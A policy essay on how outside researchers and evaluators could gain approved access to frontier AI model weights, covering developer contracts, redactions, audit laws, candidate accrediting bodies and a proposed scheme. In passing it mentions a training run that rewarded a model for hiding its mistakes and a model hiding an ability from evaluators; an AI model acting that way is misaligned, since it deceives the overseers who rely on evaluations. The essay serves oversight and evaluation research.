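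An unusual clause in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests that the statement is true or Apollo can establish it independently. The clause would cover, for example, an engineer's remark that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted in thezvi.

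The clause has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But it lets OpenAI decline to confirm an inconvenient remark, and readers would learn only that something remained unconfirmed. Asking for an attestation could also reveal who had been talking, and after the October dismissals, some employees might decide not to take the risk of talking. It would be better for Apollo to give the remark, without the employee's name, to an independent panel that could require OpenAI to produce the relevant record or explain why it didn't exist.

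### The argument over "employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought that the November agreements fell well short of this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. Evaluators who can read internal messages may find problems they would not have known to ask about.

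The assessments are also narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. All three dismissed researchers said the company was retreating from Altman's promise.

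OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also had a process for giving statements about what they had learned informally. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data.

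That is far more than the black-box access evaluators often had at the start of the year, and most critics welcomed it as a first step. But they are right that it falls short of what Altman promised. An employee can ask a colleague a question without the company approving the conversation, and doesn't usually lose all access after six weeks. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but it also lacked them when Altman made the promise.

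Apollo has better terms for publication than for access. OpenAI can't redact a report just to hide an unfavourable finding, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But a company has less need to redact a report if it decides in advance what the evaluator can see. Evaluators should so disclose any requests for access that the developer refused, as well as any redactions. METR proposed something similar in October, and also proposed private interviews with staff.

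Transluce's terms are harder to defend because OpenAI could protect its plans by disguising a model's name or delaying publication until release. The terms instead ban all public results about internal-only models, so Transluce can't warn the public about a model that OpenAI uses every day but never sells.

### Which redactions are defensible

Contracts usually use the term "confidential information", which can cover almost anything a company hasn't published. A scheme for access to model weights should instead list the grounds for redaction and limit each one.

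| Ground | When it is defensible | How a developer could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Details that would help someone cause serious harm | When they add materially to what an attacker could already find | Calling any description of a failure dangerous |
| An unrepaired security flaw | For a fixed period while the developer repairs it | Delaying the repair to delay the report |
| Personal or customer data | Nearly always, since evaluators can usually describe the problem without them | Removing a whole incident because a customer was involved |
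| Legally privileged advice | For the advice itself | Sending an embarrassing investigation to lawyers so that its facts look privileged |
| Trade secrets | When a range or general description can replace the detail | Treating the evidence for a risk as a product secret |
| Information that could speed up competitors | When an independent expert agrees that it would | Presenting a commercial worry as a safety worry |
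| An unpublished draft | Rarely, unless it contains something from another row | Hiding how a safety claim changed |
| Damage to reputation, sales or a share price | Never | None, because the contract would exclude it |

The fifth and sixth grounds cause most of the difficulty, because information about how a company builds its models may also be the best evidence of how risky those models are. A METR report from November 2026 shows how much can be removed on these grounds.

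Over 11 weeks, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Their scores on a combined measure of benchmarks had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

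METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than it has over METR's embedded team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

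Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The roadmap argument is serious. If METR had explained which uses of AI saved the most time, competitors could have copied them. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. Since its safety concern and its commercial interest both favour secrecy, Anthropic shouldn't be the only one to weigh secrecy against publication. Asking whether it would have removed the same details from a favourable report doesn't help much here, because a report that found no acceleration would have contained no roadmap to remove.

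The redactions do the most harm where the evidence is ambiguous, because readers can't hear from other experts who might interpret it differently. If the hidden evidence were a single number, METR could confirm it and readers would lose little. But METR said much of what it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

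An independent expert with no ties to a competitor should read the unredacted version and decide whether each redaction is necessary. Redactions for trade secrets should expire, perhaps after 18 months, unless the developer can show that the information would still help a competitor.

### How a reader can tell that a redaction mattered

A black bar shows that something is missing but not whether it was important. METR does better by stating whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Its November report also has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such details help readers decide which conclusions to trust more. The estimate of 1.9 comes with a published interval and a named measure. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing, so readers have to take METR's finding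 on them largely on trust.

Evaluators could be more precise by giving two estimates for each main conclusion, one based on the published evidence and one based on all the evidence. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 30% chance that a model is hiding an ability from the published evidence alone, and a 75% chance from all of it. The odds have risen from 3:7 to 3:1, so the redacted evidence has multiplied them by seven. Readers still can't check that evidence, but they know how much the conclusion depends on it. If the two estimates were 70% and 75%, the redactions would hardly matter.

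This wouldn't reveal whether the developer had persuaded the evaluator to change the conclusion itself. To check that, someone needs to see the draft from before the developer commented. The evaluator could give the approval panel a sealed copy of that draft and publish its hash, so that nobody could replace the copy unnoticed. After publication, the panel would compare the two versions and report any change in the conclusions, with the reason. Some changes would be harmless, because developers find real mistakes.

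The panel could also test whether the redacted report is misleading by asking a qualified person who had seen only the public version to write down her conclusions. If she thought the model was safe and the evaluator didn't, the redactions would have changed the report's meaning even though every remaining sentence was true. The panel could then order the developer to restore some of the evidence, or let the evaluator add a plain warning.

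The scheme could give the developer ten working days to comment on the deception team's results and request redactions on the listed grounds. The team would correct factual mistakes, publish any remaining disagreement, and state the ground for each redaction. The panel would settle disputes within another ten days. If the developer missed its deadline, the team could publish, provided the output check had found nothing dangerous.

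None of these checks would catch an evaluator who softened the first draft to stay on good terms with the developer. METR and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report suggests that even evaluators who disclose a great deal feel this pressure. The pressure would be weaker if the developer had no say in whether evaluators got access again.

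## Which institution could approve access to frontier model weights

Developers now decide who gets access to their models' weights. A government AI institute, a statutory accreditor, the EU's AI Office, a public research computing service or an independent non-profit could take over that decision. Each has something that a scheme for approving access needs, but none could run one without a new law or a contract with the developers.

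### Auditing a company and admitting a researcher

American lawmakers have recently paid a lot of attention to letting outsiders check AI companies, mostly through audits. An auditor checks whether a company has followed a rule or managed a risk that somebody else has named, while a researcher chooses her own question, which may have nothing to do with any rule. For example, the deception team wants to know how a model represents a falsehood, and a company could pass every audit without anyone learning the answer.

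| Measure | Status | What it provides for | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit of compliance with the Act | Yes, if they are large enough |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, with criteria due by January 2028 | State designation of organisations that assess AI risks | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, with a registry due by January 2029 | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | It regulates the auditors |
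| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Licensed verifiers and a separate yearly audit | Yes, if they are large enough |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Outside assessment of safety practices | No, it is voluntary |

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies in full to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must give its auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on the company's premises.

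The clause doesn't mention weights. An auditor could argue that she needs to run the model to check the company's claims about the model's dangerous abilities. She would have more trouble arguing that she needs the model's activations, because her job is to check compliance with the Act. The clause doesn't help researchers who aren't the auditor.

The Act does remove a small obstacle to voluntary access. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but lending the model to someone mainly for research doesn't count as deployment. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar exception for developing or evaluating a model, but leaves out the word "researching". If the bill is read literally, an interpretability study might count as deployment. Congress could fix this by adding the word.

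Under the Illinois Act, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, whereas under the bill it would be one even if nobody came to harm. Under the bill, a researcher who lent her login to a colleague could therefore cause a reportable incident, so her contract would need to specify exactly whose access the developer has authorised.

California's SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for this status. The criteria must cover whether an organisation is free from the control of the company it assesses. The organisation may charge that company market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result.

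No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The bill's author calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because a court can consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from the model. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have made the court presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. Removing that presumption gave developers less reason to take part, but also less reason to look for a lenient verifier.

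From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling the audits it covers without registering, and bars registered auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they take part in its audit. The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier draft would have barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. That ban was stronger, because an auditor can hope for a job without negotiating for it during the audit.

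The FRONTIER Act goes further than either California law. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license verifiers. The bill calls a developer "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A verifier would judge whether such a developer's safety framework was adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, explains that a different party would audit whether the developer followed the framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred the bill to two committees on the day they introduced it.

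A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. A similar rule would make a body that approves research too cautious, because it could lose its licence for approving a harmful project but would face no penalty for refusing useful ones.

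The White House Accord relies on pledges by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A company could keep the second pledge by hiring one firm it likes, even if it refused every university that applied.

Even audits have been hard to make compulsory. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the requirement was removed during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A right of access for researchers would probably meet more resistance, since a company can predict an auditor's questions better than a researcher's.

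### Six candidates on five points

A body that approves access to model weights needs legal power over developers, or a contract that gives it equivalent power. It also has to be independent of the developers, understand the experiments, keep secrets and be willing to approve critical or unfashionable research. The ratings below are judgements about what the candidates could do in their current form.

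| Candidate | Power to compel access | Independence from developers | Technical competence | Ability to protect secrets | Openness to critical research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | They already control their own weights | None | High | High | Low if a study could embarrass them |
| UK and US government institutes | None, so they rely on agreements | Moderate | High | High | Depends on the government's priorities |
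| Statutory accreditor | Depends on its statute | High | Low at first | Moderate | High if its criteria protect such research |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Strong, but for the Commission's own evaluations | High | Moderate | Moderate | Limited to compliance and systemic risk |
| NAIRR Pilot and National Deep Inference Fabric | None | Moderate | High on interpretability | Low for closed weights | High |
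| Non-profit or professional body | None | Depends on its funding | High | Low to moderate | High if its funders don't interfere |

Only developers have clearly approved outside access to the internals of a closed model. For example, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire analyse its models during training. There is no well-documented case for any of the other five, though one could have approved access confidentially, especially a government institute, which may not publish its contracts.

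### Developers and government institutes

Developers can admit researchers without a new law, and their engineers know best what an experiment might expose. But developers also control the conditions of access. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that time, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

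Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Developers can also overlook an evaluator's conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first embedded partner was Accenture, which has a deal to encourage other companies to adopt Anthropic's tools. Neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. Developers could still take part in a fair scheme, but only if a contract bound them to someone else's decisions.

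The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff have relevant technical skills, and governments have long experience vetting people who handle secrets.

These institutes can't order a developer to open its weights, so they depend on its goodwill almost as much as a private evaluator does. If an institute approved a damaging study, its own staff might get less time with the next model. The institute would need a statute that required developers to cooperate and gave outside researchers a way to apply.

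Ministers can also change an institute's priorities. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one dropped "Safety" that June. A new name doesn't prove that the work changed, but a body that concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks may see little value in a study of flattery. Congress could give the American centre a more settled role. A June 2026 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on the centre.

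Governments also buy AI models and want their national companies to succeed. An institute might hesitate to approve a study of a model's weaknesses if its government used that model. It would be better suited to inspecting the security of the research environment and warning about dangerous experiments than to choosing which research is worthwhile.

### Regulators with legal powers

The UK Statistics Authority already does much of what a weights scheme needs, but for public data. Its terms require panel members to decide applications "free from personal or political influence". Expert assessors inspect the secure environments, so the panel doesn't have to. For appeals about an environment, the ONS chief security officer joins the appeals panel, which may also bring in an independent expert on the subject.

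The Authority has no power over AI developers. Digital Services Coordinators can make online platforms share data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but that law doesn't cover AI models. The best statutory accreditor would combine the Authority's public criteria with the coordinators' power over companies.

Parliament or the EU would have to pass a law to create a new body that approves access to frontier model weights. The law would need to name weights and activations explicitly, or developers would argue that it covered only documents. It would also need fines for developers that obstructed an approved study and penalties for researchers who leaked secrets. The new body would have to recruit interpretability researchers and security engineers, but that is easier than getting an existing AI company to judge requests for access to its own models independently.

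The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest existing power to inspect the inside of a closed model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

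The article doesn't mention model weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" includes a tool for reading activations, while a developer might answer that the Commission could learn enough from queries. Like any other applicant, the Commission would have a better case if it could explain what it couldn't learn from queries.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, including members of the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. Panel members must be independent of AI providers. An outside researcher could therefore get compulsory access to a closed model, but she would be answering the Commission's question. If the deception team wanted to follow an unexpected result unrelated to compliance, Article 92 would not obviously help them.

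The EU could create an equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act for AI models, under which researchers would propose questions and the AI Office would require developers to answer them. The Office would then both regulate companies and approve studies that might show its regulation had failed. A separate body should therefore judge the projects, even if the Office enforced the decisions.

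### Research infrastructure and non-profits

Two American public services already help researchers who lack computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, led by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers computing, data and models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, lets them run interpretability experiments on large open-weight models.

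The Fabric works much like the service a weights scheme would need. A researcher writes code that specifies which of a model's activations to record or change, and the code runs on a copy that many researchers share. She gets the results without needing hardware that can load the model. The service hosts open models, whose weights she could download anyway, so it hasn't had to protect them from a determined thief.

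Neither service can make a company hand over its weights. Companies donate some of the resources that the NAIRR Pilot distributes, so it might be reluctant to approve an awkward study of a donor's model. Copying a frontier model onto a university computing service would be unwise, but the service's engineers could help build the interface on the developer's own machines. Developers would need a contract with the service that protected their secrets and left project approval to someone else.

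An independent non-profit could start approving access sooner than a regulator could. One candidate is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies. AVERI could write criteria for research access and convene a panel, but it would have only the powers developers gave it by contract. SB 813's system of designated organisations is a precedent for recognising such a body in law, though the system would have to cover research as well as risk assessment.

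A professional body could set standards for its members, but if it also approved applications, its members would be judging their competitors and perhaps deciding whether to upset a client. For example, the chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, is also head of governance at Transluce. He may be scrupulous, but Transluce works with OpenAI and could apply for access itself.

Experts without such ties are hard to find. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company employees, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a firm that checks safety-critical systems, thinks people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. A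 non-profit with five experts would therefore struggle to decide an application about a company that three of them knew well.

### Who has proposed tiered access

Some published proposals for tiered access sort models into tiers, some sort users, and others sort the operations an outsider may carry out.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts models into tiers by how dangerous they are and sets out who may use each tier. Toh and Jain both work with the SAFE AI Foundation, an American organisation. The first tier contains limited models for education, which anyone may download. The second contains more capable models for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the models improve. The third contains frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use, for vetted purposes and with full records.

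A model's tier depends on its abilities, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The model goes into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a developer couldn't put a frontier model in the first tier by calling it a teaching tool.

Toh and Jain want an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify the tiers. They compare this with certification by developers, who can act quickly but without independent checks, and by regulators, who have authority but are slow and rely on crude thresholds. For agreement across borders, they suggest an international standards body that would publish the criteria.

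Their proposal is less helpful for a study of weights. It lists safety and alignment research in the second tier, where the models are less capable than the frontier ones that most need studying. In both upper tiers, it requires access for auditors and people who attack models to find weaknesses, but an interpretability team may be neither. The third tier admits only organisations, so a skilled independent researcher would need one to sponsor her.

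In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, use tiers to decide whether a developer should publish its weights. They propose that a developer release weights openly only if there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. This rule could leave researchers with fewer open models to study, so anyone who adopts it should also let them apply for access to closed ones.

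Charnock and colleagues' three levels and Anthropic's tiers classify what an evaluator may see, but Anthropic decides who gets into each of its tiers. GovAI and Mozilla proposed giving someone other than the developer a say in that kind of decision.

A useful scheme would base the amount of checking on the operations a project involves and have an independent body decide who may carry them out. Security conditions should depend on how dangerous the model is, but that danger alone should not rule out safety research.

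### A design that divides the work

No single candidate scores well on all five points. A scheme could instead give each one a job that suits it and bar it from jobs where it has a conflict of interest.

| Job | Body | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights and provide the computers | The developer | Can't choose researchers or reject projects |
| Inspect the environment and advise on hazards | A government AI institute | Can't judge whether a question is worth asking |
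| Accredit researchers and decide on projects | A statutory accreditor with an expert panel | Never handles the weights |
| Build the research interface and keep the log | A public research computing service | Can't approve projects |
| Hear appeals | An independent tribunal | Shares no members or staff with the accreditor |

Suppose the deception team applies to study a closed model. The accreditor's staff have three working days to check that the form is complete. They then send it to the developer and the government institute, which have seven working days to comment. The developer warns that one proposed export could reveal part of the parameters, and the institute confirms this. The team agrees to export averages instead.

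The accreditor's panel then has ten working days to decide, for a total of 20. That is ambitious compared with the UK median of 50 for official statistics, but the team doesn't have to wait for the developer's approval, because the developer has no separate right to refuse. Once the panel approves the study, the developer has ten more working days to open the environment.

If the panel refuses, the team can ask the tribunal to reconsider both the procedure and the reasoning. The developer or the institute can also appeal against an approval, but only on security grounds and within five working days. The tribunal would hear secret evidence in private and publish as much of its decision as it safely could. It should decide within 20 working days, and the developer would have to keep the model available in the meantime.

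The institute could close an insecure environment at any time, but would have to close it to everyone. If it could cut off a single team, a developer might persuade it to find a security problem with a team that was about to publish something embarrassing. If the institute suspected a researcher, it could ask the accreditor to suspend her immediately and review the evidence within a few days.

The scheme could begin with developers signing identical contracts with a non-profit accreditor, which would run the panel until legislators created a public one. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would be obvious first members, though their existing promises don't oblige them to join. A developer that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and let approved studies finish.

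A contract is weaker than a statute because a developer can decline to renew it. But after a year or two of real applications, legislators could write the law with some evidence of how often the security checks failed and how often the panel refused critical projects.

### Objections

Security is the most serious difficulty. A thief could bribe, threaten or deceive anyone with access to a model's internals. Dividing the work among the institute, the accreditor, the computing service and the tribunal would increase the number of possible targets, since each body would learn something about the system. A hostile government might find it easier to place one agent in a research team than to break into the developer's network.

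The design limits this risk by leaving the only copy of the weights with the developer. Panel members would read descriptions of experiments, not the model's parameters. The interface is less secure, because a clever thief may get weights past the output checks. The scheme should therefore allow only a fixed list of operations and small exports at first, and pay skilled attackers to try to steal a harmless test model through the same interface. If they succeed, the accreditor should wait before adding riskier operations.

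The cost would be modest for the largest companies. Suppose the scheme receives 100 applications a year and approves 50. If three reviewers each spend two days on every application at $1,000 a day, reviewing costs $600,000. Ten staff at $150,000 each cost $1.5 million. Six developers each provide two engineers at $500,000 per engineer, which costs $6 million. If each approved study uses 5,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour, computing adds $750,000.

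The total is about $8.9 million, or nearly $1.5 million per developer, which would be about 0.3% of revenue for a company that just meets the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million. The cost could be several times higher if each developer had to build a separate secure facility. But the calculation suggests that engineers' time would cost more than reviewers or computing, so the interface should handle routine studies without an engineer's help.

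Finding reviewers would be harder than finding money. One hundred applications a year, with three reviewers each, would need 300 reviews. UK panel members may receive up to four applications a month by correspondence. At that rate seven reviewers would be enough, but at a more realistic two a month the scheme would need 13, plus replacements for those with conflicts of interest. That is a large share of the qualified people in a field of a few dozen organisations.

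Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Even a 20-day decision would come too late for tests before release. Evaluators the accreditor has approved in advance should run those tests, and the panel should concentrate on research that can continue after the model is public.

A researcher on a slower project might do better to wait for a similar open model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. That gap has probably changed since, and a similar model may not have the fault she suspects. Still, if the scheme took a year to decide, many applicants would reasonably give up on it.

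A government could reasonably refuse all foreign researchers, or let only its own institute see the most capable models, when a study could reveal how to attack a military system. Some people will argue that governments should decide who studies frontier weights more generally, because the weights are strategic assets. But applying these restrictions as a general rule would exclude people in most of the countries where the models are used, and would let a government hide faults in a product it had bought.

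The tribunal could hear a government's objection to a particular researcher or operation, and ask for a less drastic restriction before excluding anyone. It might, for example, let a foreign researcher write the code while a cleared colleague runs it. But a British tribunal can't easily enforce its decision against an American company if the US government has ordered that company to refuse access. Britain could respond by restricting sales of the model, but it probably wouldn't do that over one research project, because its own businesses would lose a product they use. Until governments agree to recognise each other's approvals, each country's accreditor would have real power mainly over weights held on its own territory.
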